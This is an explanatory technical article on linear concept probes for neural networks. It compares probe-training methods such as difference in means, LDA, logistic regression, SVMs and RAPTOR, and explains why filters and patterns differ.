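# Linear concept probes as explanations of neural networks: which training method to trust and how to quantify its uncertainty

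## What is a linear concept probe, and what is it meant to explain?

A linear concept probe is a statistical tool for looking inside a trained neural network. A researcher picks a concept that people have a word for, such as stripes or the past tense, and gathers some inputs that show it and some that don't. The researcher runs the network on all of them and records the numbers it computes on the way to its output, then fits a simple rule, usually a linear classifier, to find a direction in those numbers that separates the two groups. This doesn't change the network. Researchers take the direction to represent the concept, and use it to recognise the concept in new inputs or to explain what the network does with it.

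Probes take little compute, and *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) counts them among the simplest and most widely used ways to find concepts inside language models. They are also increasingly used outside research as monitors for toxicity, truthfulness and deception (*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, 2026), so misreading a probe's direction can do practical harm.

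### Activations, layers and directions

A neural network computes in stages called layers, each of which transforms the list of numbers from the previous layer into a new list. In an image classifier, the first list holds pixel values and the last holds a score for each class, such as zebra or cab. The lists in between have no obvious meaning. The list a layer computes for an input is called that input's *activation* at that layer. In GoogLeNet, an image classifier used in much of the early work, a middle layer's activation for one picture contains about 100,000 numbers. A language model's activations are shorter, typically a few thousand numbers, but each layer computes one for every word or word fragment in the text.

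A list of numbers is also a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number, and this is what lets geometry in. If pictures of striped things tend to lie further along some arrow than other pictures do, that arrow is a candidate for the network's representation of stripes. Its length usually doesn't matter, only where it points. To compare two directions u and v, researchers therefore use *cosine similarity*:

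cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The dot product u · v multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The cosine is 1 when the two directions are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. In thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.3 is far larger than expected by chance, even though the angle is still above 70 degrees.

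The *linear representation hypothesis* proposes that many concepts correspond to directions in a network's activations. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) links it to earlier findings about word vectors, the lists of numbers that older language systems assigned to each word. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) separates the hypothesis into three claims: that a simple classifier can read concepts off the activations, that pushing an activation along a direction changes the output in a matching way, and that activations are sums of such directions. High probe accuracy supports the first claim but leaves the other two open.

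The hypothesis holds better for some representations than for others. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for it as overwhelming, but notes that a direction estimated from a finite set of examples can also pick up factors that happen to occur alongside the concept. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes it as a geometric assumption that some representations violate, which makes the effect of moving along a straight line harder to predict.

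### Stripes and zebras: one probe from start to finish

The standard example is testing whether an image classifier's zebra score depends on stripes. *TCAV Image*, a tutorial for the interpretability software library Captum, demonstrates this test on GoogLeNet with real pictures.

Training a probe starts with two sets of images. The tutorial uses 120 pictures of striped textures as *concept examples* and 120 random photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, as *reference examples*. "Striped" need not be one of the classes the network learned. The sets can be small. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) reports an average of about 50 examples per concept in a widely used image dataset.

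Next, the network processes all 240 pictures, and the software stores the activation for each at a chosen layer. The tutorial does this for three neighbouring layers and analyses each layer separately.

The next step is to fit a linear classifier, which gives each activation a the score w · a + b. Training adjusts the vector w and the number b until striped pictures score above zero and the others below. The boundary is a flat surface, and w is perpendicular to it, pointing towards the striped side. In the vision literature, w is called the *concept activation vector*, or CAV, for stripes. Other methods skip the classifier and, for instance, subtract one group's average activation from the other's. The choice of method matters because, with 240 pictures in about 100,000 dimensions, many different directions separate the two groups perfectly, and the fitting rule determines which one is used.

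The probe can now score pictures it wasn't trained on, and its accuracy is the share of these held-out pictures it gets right. Sorting pictures by their cosine similarity to the direction is a quick way to see what the direction has captured. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) fitted a direction for "CEO" and sorted pictures of stripes by it. The top three were pinstripes, which suggests that the learned concept included suits and ties.

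So far zebras have played no part. To bring them in, Kim and colleagues look at the rest of the network, from the chosen layer up to the zebra score. Write h(a) for the zebra score that the remaining layers compute from an activation a. The gradient ∇h(a) lists how fast that score rises as each entry of a grows. The *sensitivity score* of a picture x is the dot product of this gradient with the concept direction v, scaled to length 1:

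S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

Moving the activation a tiny distance ε in the stripe direction changes the zebra score by about ε times S(x), so a positive S(x) means that such a move would raise the score for this picture.

One number per picture is still a lot of numbers. The *TCAV score* (for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) summarises them as a share:

TCAV score = (zebra pictures with S(x) > 0) / (all zebra pictures)

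Captum's tutorial computes the TCAV score on 50 zebra pictures. With one set of random reference pictures, the score is 1.00 at all three layers; with another, it is 0.98, 1.00 and 0.98, so at least 49 of the 50 pictures have a positive sensitivity every time. The tutorial averages gradients along a path from a baseline input to the picture, while the original method takes the gradient at the picture itself. Wenkmann and Garreau interpret a score near 1 as meaning that the concept pushes the output towards the class, a score near 0 that it pushes the output away, and a score near 0.5 that it has no consistent effect. The score counts only the sign of each sensitivity, not its size, so even a score of 1.00 is compatible with a small effect.

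Kim and colleagues recognized that the procedure always returns a direction, even when both sets of pictures are random. They therefore refit the direction many times, typically 500, against fresh random pictures, and keep a concept only if its average TCAV score differs reliably from 0.5. In GoogLeNet, this check removed a spurious result in which *dotted* scored high for zebras. The score can still vary from run to run, even for genuine concepts.

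### From thermometers to concept tests

This use of the word "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They compared probes to thermometers that take readings at many points in a network without affecting it. Their probes predicted the same classes as the network itself. In ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, probe error was 99% on the raw pixels, 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last, with an almost unbroken decline in between.

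Probe accuracy can rise from layer to layer even though later layers are computed from earlier ones and can't contain more information about the image. Alain and Bengio explain this by saying that a network rearranges information into a form that a simple classifier can use. Probe accuracy measures how well a linear classifier can use the information in an activation, so it depends on both the activation and the classifier.

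They also tested probes on a handwritten-digit network before any training, when its weights were still random. The probe error fell from 8% to 2% through the random layers, so a probe can be accurate even when the network has learned nothing.

A year later, Kim and colleagues let the user define the concept with examples, whereas Alain and Bengio had mostly used the classes from training. They also added the sensitivity step, which connects the direction to the output. In GoogLeNet, they found that red mattered for classifying fire engines. Using 30 search-engine pictures per concept, they also found that arms mattered for classifying dumbbells.

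The TCAV paper checked the method against a known answer by training four networks on pictures with captions written into them. The share of correct captions differed between networks, so each could learn to rely on the caption, the picture or both. A network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed roughly which it relied on, and the TCAV scores closely tracked that accuracy. Fifty people who tried to judge the same thing from saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, were right 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The result is encouraging, but the test was easy because captions and objects are very different, and it covered only a few classes.

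### Three jobs for one direction

A concept direction can be used for three purposes, and much of the confusion about probes comes from treating success at one as evidence of success at the others.

- **Detecting** the concept: given a new input, is it striped?
- **Describing** how the network encodes the concept: when an input becomes more striped and all else stays equal, which way does the activation move?
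- **Testing or changing** what the network does with the concept: does the zebra score depend on stripes, and what happens to the output when someone adds the stripe direction to the activations while the network runs? Adding it in this way is known as *steering*.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) draw part of this distinction in *α-TCAV*. They use a probe's accuracy to judge whether a network encodes a concept, and sensitivity scores to judge whether it uses the concept in a prediction. Description is easier to overlook, but brain researchers encountered it long ago. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* contrasts a surgeon, who must know where a brain function originates before cutting, with a brain–computer interface for paralysed patients, which must read out a mental state accurately. These two purposes require different analyses of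 the same recordings.

A simple calculation shows how much the jobs can differ. It applies to a network an example from another brain-imaging paper, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first equals c − n, where c is the strength of the concept and n is noise unrelated to it. The second equals n.

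Adding the two entries cancels the noise and gives c. The best probe is therefore the direction (1, 1), which detects the concept perfectly but wrongly describes how the concept changes the activations. When the concept gets stronger and the noise stays the same, only the first entry changes, so the activations move along (1, 0). The probe's direction is 45 degrees away from this (a cosine similarity of 0.71) because it gives equal weight to the second entry, which doesn't depend on the concept.

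If the rest of the network outputs the second entry, its output is pure noise, unrelated to the concept. The gradient is still (0, 1) for every input, and its dot product with the probe's direction (scaled to length 1) is 0.71. Every sensitivity score is therefore positive, and the TCAV score is 1.00, the maximum. Steering along the probe's direction would also raise the output, but only because it increases the noise entry. Along (1, 0), the sensitivity is correctly zero.

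The two-entry example is contrived, but milder versions of the gap occur in real networks. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help. A small non-linear probe still recovered tense from the models' activations with 78 to 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Probe accuracy was about the same for models trained on sentences of mixed tense. Much of the tense information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors the models started with, and to have remained even though it didn't help with the task.

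*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) tested linear probes for steering language models. Probes for 50 concepts in four models reached a median accuracy of 93.8%. When each probe's direction was restricted to the 128 directions to which the model's output was most sensitive, accuracy fell to 90.4%, but steering improved by a median of 17% to 118%, depending on the model. The steering score measured both how strongly the concept came through and how fluent the text remained. The ordinary probes had evidently put much of their weight on directions that helped to recognise the concept but had very little effect on the output.

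Anyone who fits a probe therefore needs to know which method to trust for the job, since a probe that detects a concept very well may still be a poor description of how the network represents it and a poor tool for changing the network's output. They also need to know how uncertain the probe's direction is, since a different set of 120 random photographs would have produced a different direction.

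## How does each method turn labelled activations into a direction?

All the supervised methods start from n activations a₁, …, aₙ, each a list of d numbers. Each activation aᵢ has a label yᵢ, which is +1 for a concept example and −1 for a reference example. Some methods put averages of these activations into a formula. Others search for the classifier with the smallest *loss*, a number that measures how badly a classifier fits the labels. In the striped-texture example, n was 240 and d was about 100,000, and having so many more dimensions than examples causes problems for most of the methods below.

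### Subtracting averages

The simplest method is the difference in means. Write μ₁ for the average activation of the concept examples and μ₀ for that of the reference examples. The direction is

v = μ₁ − μ₀

The difference in means requires no tuning, and the same examples always give the same direction. A detector also needs a threshold, usually set halfway between the two means. In *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) keep the direction and fit only the threshold, by logistic regression. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, point out that many language-model researchers steer with this vector and call the technique contrastive activation addition.

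Although it involves no training, the difference in means does solve an optimisation problem, which Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, write down. With equally large groups, the vector w that minimises

Σ ‖aᵢ − yᵢw‖²

is half the difference in means. This w predicts the activation from the label, whereas a classifier predicts the label from the activation.

FastCAV, which Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, proposed for large image networks, subtracts the mean of all the examples from the concept mean. The result is the same direction again. With n₁ concept examples and n₀ reference examples, the overall mean m is a weighted average of the two group means, so it lies on the straight line between them:

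m = (n₁μ₁ + n₀μ₀) / (n₁ + n₀)

μ₁ − m = n₀ / (n₁ + n₀) × (μ₁ − μ₀)

The factor is ½ with equal groups and 0.9 with 50 concept and 450 reference examples. It changes only the vector's length, so Schmalwasser and colleagues' measurements of FastCAV directions also hold for the difference in means. Apart from length, only the threshold can differ, because FastCAV's boundary runs through the overall mean, which is the midpoint between the group means only when the groups are equally large.

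### Correcting for spread

The difference in means ignores how much activations vary within each group. Suppose the striped pictures are slightly brighter on average, but brightness varies widely within both groups. The difference in means then includes a brightness component, which adds noise to every score.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects for this with the within-class covariance Σ, a d × d matrix that describes how activations vary among examples with the same label:

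w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Multiplying by the inverse covariance reduces the weight on directions in which examples from the same group vary widely. The resulting direction gives scores with the largest ratio of between-group to within-group variance. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance, no other score separates them better. Language-model researchers also call this method a covariance-adjusted mass-mean probe, and it is one of the three probes in *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026).

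The formula breaks down when examples are scarce. For activations of 100,000 numbers, Σ has 10 billion entries, and 240 examples in two groups can vary in at most 238 independent directions. The estimated variance in all the others is zero, so the matrix has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a constant λ to its diagonal (I is the identity matrix):

w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Sadeghi and Becker use λ to control the strength of the correction. When λ is very large, the covariance has almost no effect and the direction is close to the difference in means. Lowering λ strengthens the correction. Take the two-entry activation from the previous section, whose entries were concept minus noise and noise. If the concept has one fixed strength in each group and the noise has variance s², the formula gives a direction proportional to (s² + λ, s²). For very large λ this is (1, 0), the way the activation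 moves when the concept changes. At λ = s² it is (2, 1), and as λ goes to zero it approaches (1, 1), the perfect detector.

The effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the activations. Sadeghi and Becker found an average within-class variance per entry of about 0.01 in a LLaMA model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. A λ of 1 would remove almost all of the covariance correction in the LLaMA model and have almost no effect on it in the Gemma model. They therefore report λ as a multiple of this average variance.

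With too few training examples, the direction found at small λ is no longer the true discriminant. It becomes the part of μ₁ − μ₀ that is perpendicular to all variation within the groups, so every training example in a group gets the same score. The training groups separate perfectly because there are too few examples to show how they vary. Schmalwasser and colleagues compared six methods on eight image networks, and plain LDA had the lowest held-out accuracy in seven of them. In a RegNetY network, its accuracy was 63%, compared with 97% for the difference in means.

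Ridge regression looks like a different method but belongs to the same family. It treats the labels as numbers and fits them by least squares, with a penalty on long weight vectors:

minimise Σ (yᵢ − w·aᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

Ridge regression also has a formula for its solution, but the matrix it inverts contains the total spread of the activations instead of the within-class covariance. Total spread is within-class spread plus a term along μ₁ − μ₀, which changes only the length of the solution. Ridge regression with penalty λ therefore gives the same direction as w(λ/n) above. The difference in means, FastCAV, LDA and ridge regression all belong to the same one-parameter family, so choosing among them amounts to choosing λ. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses another one-parameter family, continuum regression, to move between a linear probe and the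 difference in means.

### Training a classifier

Logistic regression has no formula for its answer. It turns the score w·a + b into a probability that the concept is present, and an optimiser adjusts w and b to minimise

Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·aᵢ + b)))

An example far on the wrong side of the boundary adds a lot to this loss, while one far on the correct side adds almost nothing. Least squares also penalises examples for being too far on the correct side.

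A linear support vector machine (SVM), the usual choice in the vision literature, replaces this smooth curve with the *hinge loss* and adds a penalty on length:

Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·aᵢ + b)) + λ‖w‖²

An example whose score is on the correct side by more than 1 has no influence on the direction. The remaining examples, the *support vectors*, determine it. LDA would give the same direction if it used only the support vectors.

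In high dimensions, nearly all the examples can be support vectors. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained SVMs on 50 concept pictures and 50 random ones in seven networks. Depending on the network, 52% to 88% of the concept pictures and 79% to almost 100% of the random ones were support vectors. The researchers argue that the SVM's direction should then be close to the difference in means, if the activations also vary equally in every direction. They call that assumption strong, and it evidently holds only roughly. The average cosine similarity between the two methods' directions ranged from 0.81 to 0.90 across the networks, or angles of 26 to 36 degrees.

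Logistic regression can take a penalty too. A ridge penalty, λ‖w‖², keeps all weights small, while an L1 penalty, on the sum of the weights' absolute values, sets many of them to exactly zero. Each amounts to a prior on the weights of a concept direction, normal for ridge and more sharply peaked for L1. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) uses no penalty because nobody knows which distribution real concept directions follow. However, leaving out the penalty also has consequences when the data have many dimensions.

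A very strong ridge penalty keeps the weights so close to zero that the model gives every example nearly the same score, so each example influences w about equally. The fitted w is then roughly proportional to the sum of the concept activations minus the sum of the reference activations. When the two groups are the same size, both logistic regression and the SVM therefore give the difference-in-means direction, as ridge regression does.

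### When every labelling fits

When activations have at least as many dimensions as there are training examples, a linear classifier can give each example any score, unless some activations are exact linear combinations of others. It can therefore separate the two groups perfectly. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) describes one such classifier, the shortest weight vector that fits every label exactly by least squares, which almost certainly exists when there are far more dimensions than examples. The same argument holds for shuffled labels, so perfect training accuracy is no evidence that the network represents the concept.

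Real probes routinely separate their training data perfectly. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained logistic probes on 50 pictures with a concept and 50 without it, in a late layer of ResNet-50. For all 148 concepts, the probe classified every training picture correctly. Language-model activations have fewer dimensions and the datasets are often larger, but perfect separation is still common. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a perfect linear separator in 152 of 168 cases (six datasets at 28 layers each). The solver did not always converge, so the paper treats this count as a diagnostic, not as proof.

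When the data are separable, logistic regression without a penalty has no best solution, because any classifier that gets every example right can lower its loss by making w longer. If such a classifier gives an example a score of 1 on the correct side, the loss on that example is 0.31. Multiplying all the weights by 10 moves no example across the boundary but cuts this loss to 0.00005. The weights therefore grow for as long as the optimiser runs.

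The direction of w can still settle down. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that under gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, w turns towards the *maximum-margin* direction. This is the direction of the shortest vector that satisfies

yᵢ(w·aᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example

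and it leaves the widest possible gap between the boundary and the nearest examples. An SVM that allows no training errors gives the same answer. The reason lies in the tail of the logistic loss. An example's pull on w shrinks exponentially as its score grows, so when the weights are long, only the examples nearest the boundary still pull noticeably, and these determine where w ends up. A ridge penalty that shrinks towards zero leads to the same direction. The result is for classifiers without the constant b. The common trick of adding b by appending a 1 to every activation makes the margin calculation count b² as part of the length, and the limit is then slightly different from the standard SVM's.

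The probe's direction converges so slowly that it may never reach the maximum-margin direction. After t steps, the length of w grows like log t, and the remaining error in its direction shrinks only like 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million only halves that error, long after training accuracy has reached 100%. If the weights start at zero, every example has equal weight in the first step of gradient descent, so with groups of equal size that step gives exactly the difference in means. The number of steps is therefore a hidden setting that moves the probe from the difference in means towards the maximum-margin direction.

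The optimiser is another such setting. Adam, a popular choice in deep learning, rescales the step for each weight separately. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) proved that on separable data Adam also maximises a margin, but with the limit placed on the largest single weight instead of the length of w. Suppose all the concept examples lie at (2, 1) and all the reference examples at (−2, −1). Gradient descent turns w towards (2, 1), while Adam turns it towards (1, 1), because under Adam's limit the margin is largest when both weights are at the limit. The two directions are 18 degrees apart, and both classify every example correctly.

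This result may not fully apply to a given probe. Zhang and colleagues leave out a tiny constant that Adam software adds for numerical stability. Earlier work showed that Adam with this constant eventually behaves like gradient descent. Zhang and colleagues reply that people rarely train for long enough to see this, and their simulations with the constant support them. Their proof also assumes that each step uses all the data. According to *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025), when each step uses a single example, the limit depends on the dataset, and for some datasets it is the ordinary maximum-margin direction. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues did see Adam produce weights with a clearly different distribution in their own image probes. So if the data are separable and there is no penalty, knowing that a probe is logistic isn't enough to determine its direction.

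### RAPTOR: choosing the penalty by validation

Any ridge penalty above zero removes this ambiguity. The loss then has one minimum, at a finite w, and any sound optimiser finds it if run long enough. The penalty's strength still has to be chosen, and RAPTOR (short for Ridge-Adaptive Logistic Probe) does this separately for every model, layer and concept.

Gao and colleagues first split the labelled activations into training, validation and test sets of about 64%, 16% and 20%. They standardise each of the d entries by subtracting its training mean and dividing by its training standard deviation, so that a few entries with a large range don't dominate the penalty. On the training set they fit 100 logistic probes, with penalties spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10,000/n down to 0.01/n, where n is the number of training examples. They then choose the penalty whose probe classifies the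 validation set most accurately, taking the strongest if there is a tie.

Next, they refit the probe on the training and validation sets together, reducing the penalty in proportion to the extra data. The resulting weights apply to standardised activations, so each weight is divided by the standard deviation of its activation entry to convert it back to the network's units. Finally, they scale the vector to length 1.

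Standardising the activations changes where RAPTOR's direction points. Under a strong penalty, a plain logistic probe's direction approaches the difference in means. RAPTOR's standardisation divides each entry of that difference by the entry's standard deviation, and converting back to the original scale divides it by the same amount again. RAPTOR's direction therefore approaches that of a rough form of LDA, which corrects each entry for its own spread but ignores correlations between entries.

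The rule also selects only for detection, and Gao and colleagues note that this may not produce the best direction for steering. Accuracy is also a coarse measure. With 1,000 labelled examples, the validation set has about 160, so accuracy moves in steps of 0.6 percentage points. Several penalties can easily tie, and a single example can decide which one is chosen.

### Finding a direction without labels

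Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. To use it as a probe, von Rütte and colleagues pair activations at random, subtract one from the other in each pair, and take the first principal component of the differences. If the concept is the largest source of variation in the data, this component will point along the concept's direction.

The PCA component follows whatever varies most in the activations, which is often something other than the concept, such as topic or length. Von Rütte and colleagues found that PCA probes became noticeably less accurate when they used activations from more of the words in each reply. They suspect that the extra words made the concept less likely to be the main source of variation. The other two probes they tested, logistic regression and the difference in means, use labels to find the concept, so they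 don't need it to be the main source of variation.

PCA also does not determine the sign of the direction. A direction and its opposite explain the same amount of variation, so software may return either, and someone has to check on a few labelled examples which one points towards the concept. A wrong sign would turn a TCAV score of 1.00 into 0. Standard PCA also removes the signal researchers are looking for if they pair each concept example with a reference example, always subtract in the same order, and run PCA on the differences. The average of those differences is the difference in means, and standard PCA starts by subtracting the average.

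Contrast-consistent search also does without labels but trains a probe. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, describe the standard version. For each statement, the researcher builds one text that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No", and the probe assigns them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. Training minimises

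(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second penalises the trivial solution of 0.5 for both. Neither term uses truth labels, so any feature that takes opposite values in the two texts can satisfy them, and the sign of the direction is again undetermined.

### What the methods cost

An average needs one pass through the data, which takes about n × d operations. Training an SVM takes more, depending on the software. Schmalwasser and colleagues tried three common implementations and kept the fastest, stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each example and goes through the data many times. They timed it against averaging on the last layer before classification in eight image networks, using 60 concept pictures and 60 random ones. Computing the means was 46 times faster on average and 64 times faster at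 best. In the EVA-02 network, whose activations at that layer have about a million numbers, one direction took 6 seconds by averaging and 252 seconds by SVM, or 51 minutes and 35 hours for the 500 refits typical of a TCAV test.

Using the means instead of an SVM saved time with little loss of accuracy overall. Across all the layers and concepts that Schmalwasser and colleagues tested, the means classified better in 44% of cases and the SVM in 37%, with ties in the rest. The two differed by more than 25 points in 2.8% of cases, and the means were more accurate in nearly two thirds of those. In one layer of a ViT-B/16 network, though, the SVM reached 95% accuracy for a concept on which the means reached only 55%, little better than guessing.

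Computing time is a weaker reason to prefer the difference in means for language models, because their activations are shorter. Gao and colleagues also found this method very fast on language models, followed by logistic regression with a preset penalty. RAPTOR was slower than both because it fits about a hundred probes to get one direction.

The times in the table are for one direction in ResNet-50 and come from a smaller comparison by Schmalwasser and colleagues. "Randomness" means anything that can change the direction while the examples stay the same.

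| Method | What it optimises | Settings | Randomness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, FastCAV | Squared error in predicting activations from labels | None | None | 0.016 s |
| Ridge regression | Squared error in predicting labels, plus penalty | Penalty | None | 0.31 s |
| LDA | Between-group relative to within-group variance | Constant added to the covariance | None | 7.8 s |
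| Linear SVM | Hinge loss plus penalty | Penalty, solver, number of steps | Order of examples, if trained by stochastic gradient descent | 2.9 s |
| Logistic regression | Logistic loss, with or without penalty | Penalty, optimiser, number of steps | Order of examples, with some optimisers | 8.4 s |
| RAPTOR | Logistic loss plus ridge penalty; validation accuracy picks the penalty | Range of penalties, size of validation set | Split into training and validation sets | 100 logistic fits and a refit |
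| PCA of paired differences | Variance of the differences | How to pair, whether to centre | Choice of pairs; sign | One principal component |
| Contrast-consistent search | Consistency and confidence of paired answers | Wording of the pairs, optimiser | Starting weights; sign | Iterative training |

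## Why do the methods disagree even with unlimited data?

Two probes for stripes can disagree because each was fitted to only 120 striped pictures. More pictures would fix that, but some methods would disagree even with unlimited data because they estimate different directions. The direction a method would return with unlimited data is its *target quantity* (statisticians call it the *estimand*).

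Two properties of the activations determine most of the targets: the difference between the true group means, Δ = μ₁ − μ₀, and the within-class covariance, Σ. The difference in means targets Δ, while least squares and LDA target Σ⁻¹Δ. Logistic regression and the SVM also target Σ⁻¹Δ if both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance. The scores within each group are then normal too, so among weight vectors whose scores have the same spread, the one that separates the group means most has the lowest loss. That vector is proportional to Σ⁻¹Δ. With other distributions, the targets of logistic regression and the SVM can differ from Σ⁻¹Δ and from each other, because examples near the boundary affect these methods most.

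### Filters and patterns

The names *pattern* for Δ and *filter* for Σ⁻¹Δ come from brain imaging, where Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues use them in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014).

A pattern belongs to a *forward model*, which predicts the activation from the concept:

a = s p + noise

Here s is the strength of the concept and p is the pattern, the direction in which the activation moves when s changes. The previous section showed that with a yes-or-no label, the least-squares estimate of p points in the same direction as the difference in means, though its length may differ.

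A filter is the weight vector w in a *backward model*, which predicts the concept from the activation, s ≈ w·a. The researcher regresses the label on all the activation's entries at once, so each entry's weight depends on what the others contribute.

Haufe and colleagues explain that a filter has to amplify the concept's signal and suppress everything else. The pattern is the best direction for amplifying the signal, but suppressing the noise usually requires a different direction. For example, a classifier that detects the brain's response to a stimulus may put a large weight on activity recorded before the stimulus. That activity contains no information about the stimulus, but subtracting it removes a baseline that would otherwise obscure the response.

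A filter can depend more on the noise than on the concept. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt et al., 2017) gives an example in which the signal moves the data along (1, 0) and a *distractor*, a source of variation unrelated to the signal, moves them along (1, 1). The best filter is (1, −1), which is perpendicular to the distractor. If the distractor rotates, the filter has to rotate with it. But the filter stays the same if the signal rotates by 27 degrees and moves the data along (2, 1).

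The same researchers looked for this effect in VGG16, an image classifier. They compared each neuron's weight vector, which acts as a filter on the neuron's inputs, with a direction learned from the data. The learned direction captured more of the information in the inputs. They concluded that distractors largely determine the weights in real networks too.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Navigating Neural Space* that the distractors for a concept probe include other concepts as well as true noise. The filter for stripes therefore depends on how much brightness, colour and scenery vary in the chosen pictures. A more uniform set of reference photographs could change the filter even if Δ stayed the same.

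### The better detector can be the worse description

Suppose an activation has two entries. Within each group, both have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The concept raises the average of the first entry by 2 and leaves the second unchanged, so Δ = (2, 0). Multiplying by the inverse covariance gives

Σ⁻¹Δ ∝ (1, −0.8)

This filter is 39 degrees from the pattern, and it gives a large negative weight to an entry that doesn't depend on the concept.

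The weight is useful because the second entry predicts much of the noise in the first. Subtracting 0.8 times the second entry from the first leaves the gap between the groups at 2 but reduces the standard deviation within each group from 1 to 0.6. If the noise is normal and the threshold is halfway between the groups, accuracy is 84% along Δ and 95% along the filter.

An entry that is almost uncorrelated with the label can even get the larger weight. Haufe and colleagues constructed a case in which the groups differ only in the first channel, yet the LDA direction is (1, 2). Scores along this direction correlate with the label at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone and 0.04 for the second.

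Filter and pattern coincide for every Δ only if Σ is *isotropic*, meaning that the activations vary equally in all directions. For one particular Δ, it is enough that Δ lies along an axis of the noise cloud. In the example, the axes are (1, 1), with variance 1.8, and (1, −1), with variance 0.2, and the filter turns away from the noisy axis and towards the quiet one. The largest angle it can reach depends on the ratio κ between the largest and smallest variance:

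cos(largest angle) = 2√κ / (1 + κ)

With κ = 9, as here, the angle between the filter and the pattern can be as large as 53 degrees. With κ = 10,000 it can reach 89 degrees, which is almost perpendicular.

The angle also depends on the units of each activation entry. If every activation's first entry were 10 times larger, Δ would be (20, 0), which points in the same direction as before, but the filter would become (0.1, −0.8), which is 83 degrees from Δ. Its accuracy would still be 95%. Pahde and colleagues derive this effect for logistic regression and note that researchers who train concept vectors commonly skip the normalisation that would address it. A small cosine similarity between a trained probe and the difference in means may therefore be due only to entries having very different ranges.

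### How the penalty changes the target

Adding a ridge penalty λ to the example gives

(Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ ∝ (1 + λ, −0.8)

As in the previous section, a stronger penalty turns the direction towards the difference in means. It also costs accuracy:

| Penalty λ | Direction | Angle from the pattern | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.8) | 39° | 95% |
| 1 | (2, −0.8) | 22° | 92% |
| 10 | (11, −0.8) | 4° | 86% |
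| Very large | (1, 0) | 0° | 84% |

A penalty partly determines what the probe estimates, in addition to its usual role of preventing overfitting. These directions would still differ with unlimited data, when there is no overfitting to prevent.

The effective strength of ridge regression's penalty is λ/n, so if λ is fixed, collecting more data turns the probe's direction away from the pattern even though the network hasn't changed. With λ fixed at 1,000 in this example, the angle between them is about 4 degrees with 100 examples, 22 degrees with 1,000 and 38 degrees with 100,000, apart from sampling error.

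An L1 penalty, which sets many weights to zero, doesn't solve the problem either. Haufe and colleagues point out that a filter may have few non-zero weights when the signal it extracts is present in many channels, or many when the signal is present in only one.

### Converting a filter into a pattern

Haufe and colleagues also provide a formula for getting from a filter to a pattern. Let C be the total covariance of the activations, with both groups taken together. For a single filter w, the pattern is

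p = C w / Var(w·a)

This is the covariance between each activation entry and the probe's score, divided by the variance of the score. When the two groups are the same size, C in the example has variances of 2 and 1 and a covariance of 0.8. Multiplying C by the filter (1, −0.8) gives (1.36, 0), which points along Δ. The result points along Δ for any LDA or unpenalised least-squares probe, so for those methods subtracting the two means gives the same direction as the conversion.

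When the probe has a penalty, the conversion no longer recovers Δ exactly and can make the error larger. In the example, it brings the probe with λ = 1 from 22 to 13 degrees from the pattern, but takes the probe with λ = 10 from 4 to 21 degrees. The formula computes how the activations vary with the probe's score. At λ = 10, the score still contains most of the noise in the first entry. The second entry shares that noise, so it also varies with the score. Haufe and colleagues warn more generally that a pattern can be no better than the signal its filter extracts.

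Brain researchers still use the conversion. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings but interprets only the size of each entry, because the penalty and correlations between sources can affect its sign. For a concept probe with labelled examples, calculating the difference in means directly is simpler and safer.

### Why invariance and erasure need the pattern

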